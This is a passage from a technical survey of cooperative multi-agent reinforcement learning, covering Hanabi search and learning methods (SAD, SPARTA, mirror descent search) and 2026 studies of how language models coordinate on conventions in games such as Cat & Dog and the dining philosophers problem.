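The Bayesian action decoder avoids this by experimenting with whole prescriptions that all players know. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduces a simpler remedy. During training, Bob also sees the action Alice would have taken without exploring, which raises the 65% to 100%. In Hanabi, the agents still receive a basic public belief based on hints and card counts, but the program doesn't update it to reflect what each action implies. Each agent's recurrent network, which carries a memory from turn to turn, has to learn those implications.

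On the small game with payoffs of 8 and 10, this extra signal raised independent learners' average from about 9.5 to 9.97. In Hanabi, it helped more with five players than with two. Over 13 training runs, adding it to value decomposition raised the average score from 21.18 to 22.06 with five players, but only from 23.83 to 23.87 with two. The best two-player run reached 24.08. Each run took up to 72 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics processors. Like the Bayesian action decoder, the method has no guarantee.

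With more players, a hand-written convention does much better. Programs that use "hat-coding", named after a type of logic puzzle, use a single hint to tell every other player what to do. Suppose five players agree on eight instructions, numbered 0 to 7, and on which one suits each hand. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands and picks a hint that stands for the remainder after dividing by 8. If the numbers are 3, 5, 1 and 6, the total is 15 and the remainder is 7. The player whose number is 5 sees that the other three hands total 10, and works out that only a 5 would leave a remainder of 7.

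One such program averages 24.89 with five players, while the best learned policy in Hu and Foerster's experiments scored 23.01. The whole team has to adopt the code, since a player who uses it alone gives hints the others can't understand. Hu and Foerster suggest that their learners score lower because they don't explicitly explore different conventions.

### Searching before each move

A player can also improve a learned policy during the game. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called SPARTA, which starts from a blueprint, a policy that all the players have agreed on. The blueprint may be a trained network or a hand-written program.

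Suppose only Alice searches. Her program tracks the probability of each hand she might hold, assuming Bob follows the blueprint. On her turn, it draws hands according to these probabilities, tries each of her actions, plays out the rest of the game with the blueprint, and averages the scores. She takes the action with the highest average if it beats the blueprint's action by more than 0.05 points.

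This is Bertsekas's rollout, a single step of policy improvement, except that one agent applies it to its own information state. Because Bob's policy is fixed, the single-agent proof applies and Alice's search can't lower the expected score. Bob may misread an unusual action of hers, but her simulations include his reaction.

Averaging a limited number of simulated games adds an error. Lerer and colleagues prove that

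$$V_{\text{search}}-V_{\text{blueprint}}\ \ge\ -\frac{2T\Delta m}{\sqrt N},$$

where $T$ is the length of the game, $\Delta$ the range of possible scores, $m$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of simulated games per decision. For 65 turns, 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, the theorem promises that search loses at most 650 points, in a game where nobody can lose more than 25. Getting the bound down to a tenth of a point would take over 400 billion simulations per move. So the theorem establishes that the error vanishes in the limit, but the evidence that search helps at realistic budgets is experimental.

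That evidence is strong. Search by one player raised the best two-player policy from 24.08 to 24.53, and the share of perfect games from 56% to 71%. There are no reliable statistics for people, but experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that top pairs might manage 60% to 70% when they aim for perfect games. Search helped with more players too, and even improved hat-coding:

| Players | Best learned policy | With search by one player | Hat-coding | With search by one player |
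|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.08 | 24.53 | 19.45 | 22.78 |
| 3 | 23.99 | 24.61 | 24.20 | 24.83 |
| 4 | 23.81 | 24.49 | 24.83 | 24.96 |
| 5 | 23.01 | 23.91 | 24.89 | 24.94 |

Training a new policy on the search results and then searching again turns this single step into approximate policy iteration. Lerer and colleagues tried one round with SmartBot, a hand-written program that averages 22.99 with two players. Search raised its average to 24.21. A network trained to imitate the searching player scored 23.32 without search and 24.37 with it. They note that repeating the process might never reach an optimal joint policy, even with perfect imitation.

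### What changes when everyone searches?

If both players search in this way, the argument that search improves on the blueprint no longer holds, because Bob interprets Alice's action as if she had followed the blueprint when she may not have. With SmartBot as the blueprint, two players who searched independently and took every apparent improvement scored about 14 on average, compared with 22.99 without search. When they departed from the blueprint only for larger gains, their best average was 24.18, which was no better than search by one player.

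If Bob's partner departs even slightly from the blueprint, Bob's belief can rule out every hand, including the one he holds, according to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning (2022)*.

To interpret Alice's action correctly, Bob has to repeat her search. But her search used his cards, which he can't see, so he has to run it for every hand he might hold. That could mean nearly 10 million searches for one action. Alice has to run the same searches to know what he will conclude.

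SPARTA reduces this work by delaying the searches until the number of possible hands falls below a limit the players have agreed on. Later hints and discards rule out many of the hands that seemed possible when Alice acted, perhaps leaving 100,000 of 10 million. Before the number falls below that limit, Alice can keep searching while Bob follows the blueprint, so at least one player can always search.

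With a limit of 10,000 hands, a player could search on 86% of turns instead of 50%. SmartBot's score rose from 24.21 to 24.48, but a game took about 90 core-hours instead of two. With the best learned blueprint and a limit of 2,000 hands, the pair averaged 24.61 and got a perfect score in 75.5% of games. The theorem that search does no worse than the blueprint also applies to this version, because the players' beliefs are correct again.

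Even so, each search assumes that everyone returns to the blueprint afterwards, so it can't find an unusual hint that helps only if the partner also responds in an unusual way. Checking all such joint changes would be intractable, so *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination (2022)* searches only for those that a partner should be able to work out. In 200 positions suited to a manoeuvre called a finesse, this raised the average score from 17.52 to as much as 18.58.

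### Replacing exact beliefs and longer searches with networks

Keeping a probability for every possible hand takes a lot of time and memory. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to guess a player's hand, one card at a time, from what the player has seen. It also stops each simulated game after a few moves and uses the blueprint's value estimate for the rest.

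With one player searching in a two-player game, search with learned beliefs averaged 24.48 points and took 47 seconds per game. Exact search from the same blueprint averaged 24.52 and took 215 seconds. With a larger blueprint, trained for 72 hours, search averaged 24.62 with learned beliefs and 24.66 with exact ones, the highest two-player average reported until then. When each player holds seven cards, exact search runs out of memory, but search with learned beliefs raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

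SPARTA's theorem does not apply to learned belief search, because it assumes correct beliefs and the network only estimates them. The network is trained on games played by the blueprint, so its estimates can be poor in positions the blueprint seldom reaches. This may be why simulating games to the end scored slightly lower than stopping after 16 moves. When both players used learned belief search independently, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34.

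*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* addresses the limit on joint changes. Before a move, the program samples possible situations from the public belief and briefly continues training the blueprint network on them. This changes both players' behaviour together, so it can find a new action for Alice that depends on a new response from Bob. The players adopt the new policy only if it beats the blueprint by a set margin in 10,000 simulated games. This check prevents most bad updates, but the training isn't guaranteed to find an improvement even when one exists.

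In normal two-player Hanabi, joint fine-tuning scored 24.62, nearly the same as joint SPARTA's 24.61. In a harder version with only two hint tokens, where there was more room for improvement, joint fine-tuning scored 23.76 to joint SPARTA's 23.67 and got a perfect score in 31% of games, compared with 27%. Each move took about three minutes. The researchers ran the joint search once and gave both players the result. In principle, each player could have run the same search from public information, but the researchers didn't test whether separate runs would produce the same policy.

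### Small steps instead of public beliefs

All players can search at once without reconstructing each other's searches if each changes its policy only a little. Sokota and colleagues use this idea in mirror descent search, which they propose as an alternative to public-belief planning. They call a search procedure update-equivalent to a learning rule if, in any information state, it chooses actions with the same probabilities as one round of the rule would. If a learning rule improves the joint policy when every agent applies it in every information state, the update-equivalent search also improves it.

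Ordinary one-step search corresponds to policy iteration, in which each agent switches straight to its best action. In the evasion game, where Alice and Bob get 1 for choosing different rooms and 0 otherwise, this fails when both switch at once. If each goes left with probability 0.9, their average payoff is 0.18. Going right is then worth 0.9 to each and going left only 0.1, so both switch to the right and the payoff drops to 0.

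Mirror descent search instead multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta\bar q}$, where $\bar q$ is the action's estimated value. With a step size of $\eta=1$, each person's probability of going left falls to about 0.8, and the payoff rises to 0.32. With $\eta=10$, both almost always go right, and the payoff is under 0.01. The improvement theorem holds only for small enough steps, because the sum of the individual gains then outweighs the loss from the agents changing at the same time.

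The Hanabi program departs from the theorem in three ways. First, it estimates values from 10,000 sampled hands instead of computing them exactly. Second, the network that supplies those hands was trained on games with a partner who followed the blueprint, but the partner now searches too. Third, the player takes the most probable action after the update instead of sampling from the new probabilities, so even a small update can change its behaviour completely. In experiments, the score rose with the step size up to a point and then fell, which is consistent with large steps making the beliefs too inaccurate.

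Sokota and colleagues compare these two-player scores. The seven-card game has only four hint tokens, and the times are for the normal five-card game.

| Search method | Players searching | Time per move | Five cards | Seven cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | not applicable | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| SPARTA with exact beliefs | one | 3 seconds | 24.57 | not feasible |
| SPARTA with exact beliefs | both | 450 seconds | 24.61 | not feasible |
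| Fine-tuning | one | 35 seconds | 24.59 | 24.14 |
| Fine-tuning | both | 180 seconds | 24.62 | 24.18 |
| SPARTA with learned beliefs | one | 1 second | 24.52 | 24.17 |
| Mirror descent search | both | 2 seconds | 24.62 | 24.28 |

In the five-card game, the top scores are too close to rank, and mirror descent search's advantage is speed. In the seven-card game, mirror descent search scores 0.10 higher than joint fine-tuning, a lead nearly three times the statistical uncertainty. Joint fine-tuning took 310 seconds a move in that game, partly because it had to keep correcting its beliefs during play, using a technique from Sokota, Hu and colleagues' *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*.

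*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search (2021)* had already used this update in Hanabi to strengthen a policy that imitates people. The strengthened policy scored much higher when playing with copies of itself and predicted human moves at least as well as before. Sokota and colleagues later proved that such an update can improve the joint policy when every player uses it.

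### How well do language models play?

Recent work has turned to agents not trained specifically for Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with a separate copy of the same model in each seat. Each model played ten games at each team size. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points. Grok-3-mini, for example, averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four.

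Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. R3D2, a 2025 agent that trained on written descriptions of Hanabi games so that one network can handle different team sizes, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. The language models kept their points after a third mistake, so the gap between them and the specialised programs is somewhat wider than the difference in scores. But the specialised programs had practised Hanabi for up to billions of moves.

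Part of the models' difficulty was keeping track of what each player could deduce from past hints. In the setting that produced most of the best scores, the prompt listed these deductions, gave strategic advice and told the model to calculate probabilities. In another setting, models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn. Four of the strongest models scored 2.7 points lower on average with notes, with losses ranging from about 1.2 for o3 to 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with the deductions supplied, the models scored well below the specialised programs, so poor tracking can't fully explain the gap.

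Ramesh and colleagues greatly improved an open model with 4 billion parameters by training it on only about 6,000 examples from o3's games, in which a language model had rated the possible moves. The model's average score rose by 7.5 points to about 12, within roughly three points of o4-mini's.

Language-model scores also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek R1 had a two-player score of 6 on an earlier benchmark, but it scored 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025)*, which tests play with unfamiliar partners, adds a written set of human conventions to the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so 18 points is a poor guide to what language models can do at the end of 2026.

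## What do the guarantees cover once the agents are on their own?

The guarantees cover a team in which each agent follows its part of the planned joint policy and receives every observation that the plan relies on. Almost none of the theorems cover a partner who follows a different plan, even if that plan is also optimal.

In this summary of the main methods, a "model" means the exact rules of the game, including all its probabilities and rewards.

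| Method | Needed to compute the policies | Needed during play | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with exact public beliefs | model | identical plans and every public observation | optimal joint policy | prescriptions multiply exponentially with private information |
| Planner that sees only the time (FB-HSVI) | model | own history | optimal joint policy | histories multiply exponentially |
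| Growing and pruning controllers | model | own memory, any shared random numbers | as close to the optimum as desired | controllers outgrow the computer |
| Best responses in turn (JESP) | model | own history | payoff never falls; Nash equilibrium | time grows exponentially with the number of steps |
| Multiagent rollout | model or simulator, base policy | shared state or belief, earlier agents' choices | no worse than the base policy | communication and waiting |
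| Risk-seeking updates with little memory (RS-CPI) | model | own observation, memory and the time | local optimum | tuning and restarts |
| Trust-region updates in turn | exact advantages, visible state | the state | payoff never falls; approaches Nash equilibria | tiny steps |
| Independent Q-learning | own actions, observations and rewards | own information | nothing in general | can cycle or settle on a poor outcome |
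| Distributed Q-learning | visible state, no randomness in the game | the state | optimal joint policy | fails when rewards are random |
| One-bit feedback | visible state, one reliable bit per agent per phase | the state | close to the best equilibrium in the long run | very long exploration |
| CAPI | model, value network | finished joint policy, or identical planners | nothing | thousands of candidates per decision |
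| Bayesian action decoder | model, approximate beliefs | identical networks, random seed and public observations | nothing | billions of training steps |
| SPARTA, one player searching | blueprint, simulator | a partner who keeps to the blueprint | no worse than the blueprint, apart from sampling error | seconds per move |
| SPARTA, everyone searching | blueprint, simulator | ability to reproduce the others' searches | the same | minutes per move |

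Every method here that guarantees an optimal joint policy despite private information needs an exact model of the game. Distributed Q-learning needs no model, but every agent must observe the state. No method in the table guarantees an optimum for agents that must learn an unknown game from private observations without exchanging messages.

### What must identical copies share?

When each agent runs its own copy of the coordinator, the copies need to have the following in common:

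- **The plan itself**, including the version of any neural network.
- **A rule for breaking ties.** In 12-item Trade Comm, Alice has 12!, or about 479 million, equally good ways of assigning words to items. Copies that break ties differently will almost certainly use different codes.
- **The random numbers**, and their place in the sequence. If one copy draws an extra number, all its later draws will differ from the other's.
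- **The public observations**, in the same order.

If the program searches during play, the copies also need to search the same amount. If each copy searches for two seconds, the one on the faster computer will score more candidates and may pick a different prescription. Even rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied candidates a copy picks.

A missed observation can do lasting damage. Suppose Alice and Bob play Trade Comm with two items, apples and bananas, and can communicate only by flashing a torch or leaving it dark. Under their plan, Alice flashes if she has bananas. If she flashed, Bob flashes if he has apples, and if she didn't, he flashes if he has bananas. This plan is optimal because each always learns the other's item.

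Now suppose that Alice has bananas, Bob has apples, and Bob is looking the other way when she flashes.

| Event | Alice's copy | Bob's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice flashes | records a flash | records darkness, so Alice must have apples |
| Bob chooses his reply | expects a flash if he has apples | tells him to stay dark, because he has apples |
| Bob stays dark | concludes that he has bananas | concludes that Alice now knows he has apples |
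| Both request a trade | bananas for bananas | apples for apples |

Each copy holds a belief that is certain but wrong. Alice saw Bob's reply correctly but decoded it with a rule he wasn't using. Neither copy can detect the error, because everything it has recorded was possible under the plan.

The risk grows over a long game. If one agent misses 1% of public messages and the copies can't resynchronise, they have a 52% chance of still agreeing after 65 messages.

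Bob could confirm each message, but his confirmation might get lost too, and then Alice wouldn't know whether he had seen her flash. This is the same regress that kept the game-show players from opting in. A planner can instead treat an unreliable message as a private observation. It would then account for the risk of making Bob's code depend on Alice's flash, and could have him flash for apples whether or not he saw hers. Alice would then at least learn his item. However, this approach gives the planner more private information to handle.

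In the model that Al-Husseini and colleagues use for intermittent communication, agents in contact read and add to a shared record and follow a joint plan based on it, while an agent out of contact acts on its own memory. The dated tables in Kiremitci and Sayin's method let a later message fill a gap, but only if the information is still useful when it arrives.

### What happens when two optimal teams swap partners?

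Agents that communicate perfectly with their own partners can still fail with partners who use different codes. Suppose two teams have each solved 12-item Trade Comm, and each chose its codes at random, one for Alice's words and one for Bob's. Every item has its own word, so both teams always get a payoff of 1. If the teams then swap Bobs, each Alice has a partner who uses the other team's codes.

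The new Bob hears Alice's word and looks it up in his old team's code, which gives the right item with probability 1/12. Alice decodes his reply correctly with probability 1/12 as well. The trade needs both, so it succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac1{12}\times\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac1{144},$$

or about 0.7%. According to Sokota, that is also the best that players can do without any coordination. The swapped partners would do better to ignore each other's words and always assume that they both have the same item, which works one time in twelve.

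Most swapped pairs do even worse than the average. Two random codes agree on one item on average, but 37% of the time they agree on none. A swapped pair can trade only if its codes agree on at least one item in each direction, which happens with probability $0.63^2$, or 40%. The other 60% never complete a trade.

Cross-play tests measure this loss. If training runs $i$ and $j$ each produce a policy for both seats, their cross-play score is

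$$\tfrac12\bigl[J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)+J(\pi_j^1,\pi_i^2)\bigr],$$

where the superscript gives the seat. For the two Trade Comm teams, self-play gives 1 and cross-play averages 1/144.

### What do agents give up to be compatible with strangers?

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can end the game for a payoff of 1, give up 5 to remove the wall, or signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off. Bob then either guesses the animal, for a payoff of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stops for a payoff of 0.5.

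Partners who have agreed on a code get 10 every time. But a stranger may use either code, because "on means cat" is no more natural than "on means dog".

| What the players do | Partner uses the same code | Partner's code is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice ends the game | 1 | 1 |
| Alice signals, Bob guesses | 10 | 0 |
| Alice signals, Bob stops | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice removes the wall, Bob guesses | 5 | 5 |

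Other-play, the method with shuffled labels, trains agents on the right-hand column. It maximises

$$\mathbb E_\phi\bigl[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\bigr],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping "cat" and "dog". Half the time, the relabelled partner reads Alice's signal the wrong way round, so she learns to remove the wall.

Off-belief learning reaches the same result without shuffling anything. An agent interprets past moves as if its partner had made them at random. Bob therefore learns nothing about the animal from a lit bulb, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he takes the 0.5. Alice expects this, so a signal is worth only 0.5 to her, while removing the wall is worth 5. Researchers can repeat the procedure, using the policy from one stage in place of the random partner in the next.

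Other-play and off-belief learning give different results in game E, the card game from the Tiny Hanabi suite with a safe payoff of 8 and a best payoff of 10. Only one joint policy earns 10, and no relabelling turns it into another, so other-play's objective still favours it. That policy relies on a code that strangers could have worked out, but the first stage of off-belief learning avoids the code by having player two treat player one's action as random. Any action except the safe one is then worth at most 5, so this stage produces a policy that earns 8.

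The payoff agents give up to be compatible with strangers varies a lot between games. It is 0.1 out of 1 in the lever game and half the payoff in Cat & Dog. In Hanabi the loss is small, since Hayler and colleagues report that the best methods for playing with strangers score above 24 points out of 25. Other-play can't help in Trade Comm, because every code is a relabelling of every other and none stands out.

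Agents that play together repeatedly could develop a code as they go. In ten rounds of Cat & Dog, guessing in the first round earns 0 on average, but the payoff shows both players which code they are using, so they can earn 90 over the remaining nine rounds. Removing the wall every round earns only 50 in total, but agents trained with off-belief learning would do this because the method treats even a successful signal as a random move.

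### Do language models choose the same convention?

Language models can also use the labels to coordinate, because they can read them. Two models that have never interacted might both pair the alphabetically first animal with the first signal.

Hayler and colleagues tested whether this works. They told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them. In one set-up, five models each wrote a program containing a policy for both seats. The researchers also tried adding a written principle to the prompt, which told the model to avoid any action that depends on a convention it could just as well reverse. These are the average scores in Cat & Dog:

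| Who plays together | No shared principle | Shared principle |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves of one program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Programs from the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs from different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

The models tried to use the labels but disagreed about how. Alphabetically, "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", which suggests that off means cat. Some models put "on" first and had it mean cat. In German the order of the animals is reversed, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Programs by Gemini 3 Pro always agreed with each other and scored the full 10, while pairs of programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5.

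In another set-up, the researchers prompted a model separately for each move. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 with a copy of itself and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, although removing the wall would have guaranteed 5. When given the written principle, both models always got 5. In a later test with four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all 16 pairings of models as Alice and Bob got exactly 5 in every game.

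Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information and about 5% of the time with it. It apparently acted as if its copy would default to the same code, but the copy often used a different one.

A more capable model does not reliably play more safely either. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, less than the older GPT-5.2. The strongest models available at the end of 2026 are newer than these, and the results are too erratic to support a guess about how they behave.

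The written principle has the same drawback as off-belief learning. In a ten-round game like Cat & Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 without the principle by building up a code with its copy, but took the safe payoff of 50 when given the principle.

Labels can also be worth following. In a version of game E with two equally good codes, programs from different models averaged 9.53, well above the safe 8, because most chose the alphabetical code. But in the original game, where the single best policy isn't the alphabetical one, some programs followed the alphabet and others followed the payoffs, so the average fell to 6.48.

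Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested focal points more directly. They gave models two sets of multiple-choice questions in which the only aim was to pick the same answer as someone else, and compared their results with people's. Open-weight models did about as well as people on one set and clearly worse on the other, where the obvious choice depended more on culture. When asked for the answer most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better.

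More reasoning didn't help here either. The answers were shuffled for each run, and GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification before picking whichever came first. Two agents that do this will pick different answers if their lists start with different ones.

### Who goes first?

Conventions help agents do the same thing, but sometimes agents need to do different things. This is hard for identical agents, such as Alice and Bob, who kept moving to the same room. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that identical agents can't reach the best payoff in a game of this kind without randomness.

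Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, work out how much randomness can do. If two agents choose independently from $K$ targets with the same probabilities, they choose different ones with probability at most

$$1-\frac1K,$$

which they achieve by giving every target an equal chance. If they have to meet at one target, the best choice is the reverse, with all the probability on a single target. Agents that must sometimes split up and sometimes meet therefore need to know which is which.

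Yuan and colleagues tested this with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had to take eight targets within ten steps without exchanging messages. Some targets required the agents to split up, and others required both to choose the same target at once. One agent had the public title "Leader" and the other "Follower".

| Instruction to each agent | Success when they must split up | When they must meet | Mixed |
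|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the task | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoid reversible conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Divide the work using the titles | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Under the last instruction, each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or both, puts the targets in order, and takes the share that goes with its title. The Leader might take the first target and the Follower the second. Agents in every row had titles, but titles alone weren't enough because most of the instructions gave no way to turn a title into a choice. Without the step of working out how many agents each target needs, success in mixed games fell from 99.3% to 18.0%.

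In the first column, two agents choosing uniformly at random among the remaining targets would manage all four necessary splits within ten steps about 98% of the time. The models failed so often because their choices were too predictable. Random agents would do very badly when they had to meet, though, so agents still need to know what the target requires.

A similar problem arises when agents compete for shared tools. In the dining philosophers problem, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) found that teams of language models acting simultaneously got stuck in 25% of games with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random.

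Several changes fixed this for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change | Games that got stuck |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Odd- and even-numbered philosophers reach for opposite forks first | 0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |

One round of messages does little because everyone announces a plan at the same time. A philosopher who learns that a neighbour wants the same fork can't then settle with them who gives way. Three rounds make that possible but take four to five times as many model calls. The rule about forks needs no extra calls. Most of these figures come from 20 games each, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

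The philosophers share a goal only loosely, since Hasan and BusiReddyGari calculated the team's reward after the game and the agents never saw it. Training on a reward may not help either. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B got stuck in 87% to 90% of games both with and without such training. In that study, episodes could also earn a high reward without anyone eating, so the reward was a poor measure of coordination.

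Larger teams can notice the problem and still not solve it. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes groups of ten agents whose guesses jointly determined the outcome. Agents often wrote that the group was oscillating, but they had no way of knowing which of them should change.

### Breaking a deadlock without a controller

Agents can sometimes sort out their roles during play. Hayler and colleagues placed two agents at opposite ends of a tunnel whose middle section has room for only one, a situation that has stopped real self-driving cars. The agents had to swap ends and lost a point per turn. When two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast chose each move separately, they averaged −5.6 points and never got stuck. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged −8.9 and failed in 2% of games. Neither pair had a controller or exchanged messages, but each agent knew its own role and could see after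 every turn whether the other had given way.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, designed a method for two identical robots that don't use language models. Suppose the robots have to choose different charging bays. Each keeps a number $z_i$, called its opinion, and goes left if the number is positive or zero and right if it is negative. Before committing, they adjust their opinions according to

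$$\dot z_i=-3z_i+3\tanh\bigl(3(z_i-z_j)\bigr),$$

where $\dot z_i$ is the rate of change and $z_j$ is the other robot's opinion. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the push stays between −3 and 3. To see what happens, subtract one robot's equation from the other's. The difference $d=z_1-z_2$ follows

$$\dot d=-3d+6\tanh(3d)\approx 15d\quad\text{for small } d.$$

A tiny difference therefore grows very fast. Starting from 0.001, it reaches 1 in about 0.6 units of time and ends near 2, with one opinion close to 1 and the other close to −1. The robots then go to different bays without needing predetermined roles. If one robot's opinion has already settled, the same equation pushes the other robot's opinion the opposite way.

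The method needs some small disturbance to separate the robots' opinions if they start exactly equal, because otherwise they stay equal. Each robot must also receive the other's opinion or infer it from how the other moves, and both must know which combinations of actions are acceptable. The analysis covers only two agents.

### Do language-model teams meet the theorems' assumptions?

Agents that receive two halves of one program come close. They share a single joint policy, as in centralised training for decentralised execution, and scored 9.75 out of 10 in Cat & Dog. No theorem guarantees that a model will write a good program, let alone an optimal one, but both agents will at least use the same code.

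Separate copies of a model have the same network, but each samples its own answer, and they may have different prompts or tools. Even with random sampling switched off, a server can give different answers to the same prompt. When one copy sees a light, it can't apply the coordinator's belief update and has to guess what its partner meant, because nobody issued a prescription defining what the light means.

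The guarantees of steady improvement don't apply either. They require agents to know the value of each option, and either to take turns or to make small enough changes together. Two models that read a task description and act at once meet none of these conditions.

Yet language models can avoid a poor equilibrium that many learning algorithms settle into. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, Alice can see whether Bob's lever would release a trampoline or a tiger, and she can jump or stay where she is. If she jumps only when it is a trampoline, Bob can infer from her jump that the lever is safe to pull. The good outcome requires both of them to act, but it is also an equilibrium for Alice never to jump and Bob never to pull. The learning methods MAPPO and QMIX usually end up there, while several language models worked out the better joint policy from the game's description. That game has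 only one sensible answer, whereas Cat & Dog has two equally good codes, and the models' reasoning gave them no reliable way to choose the same one.
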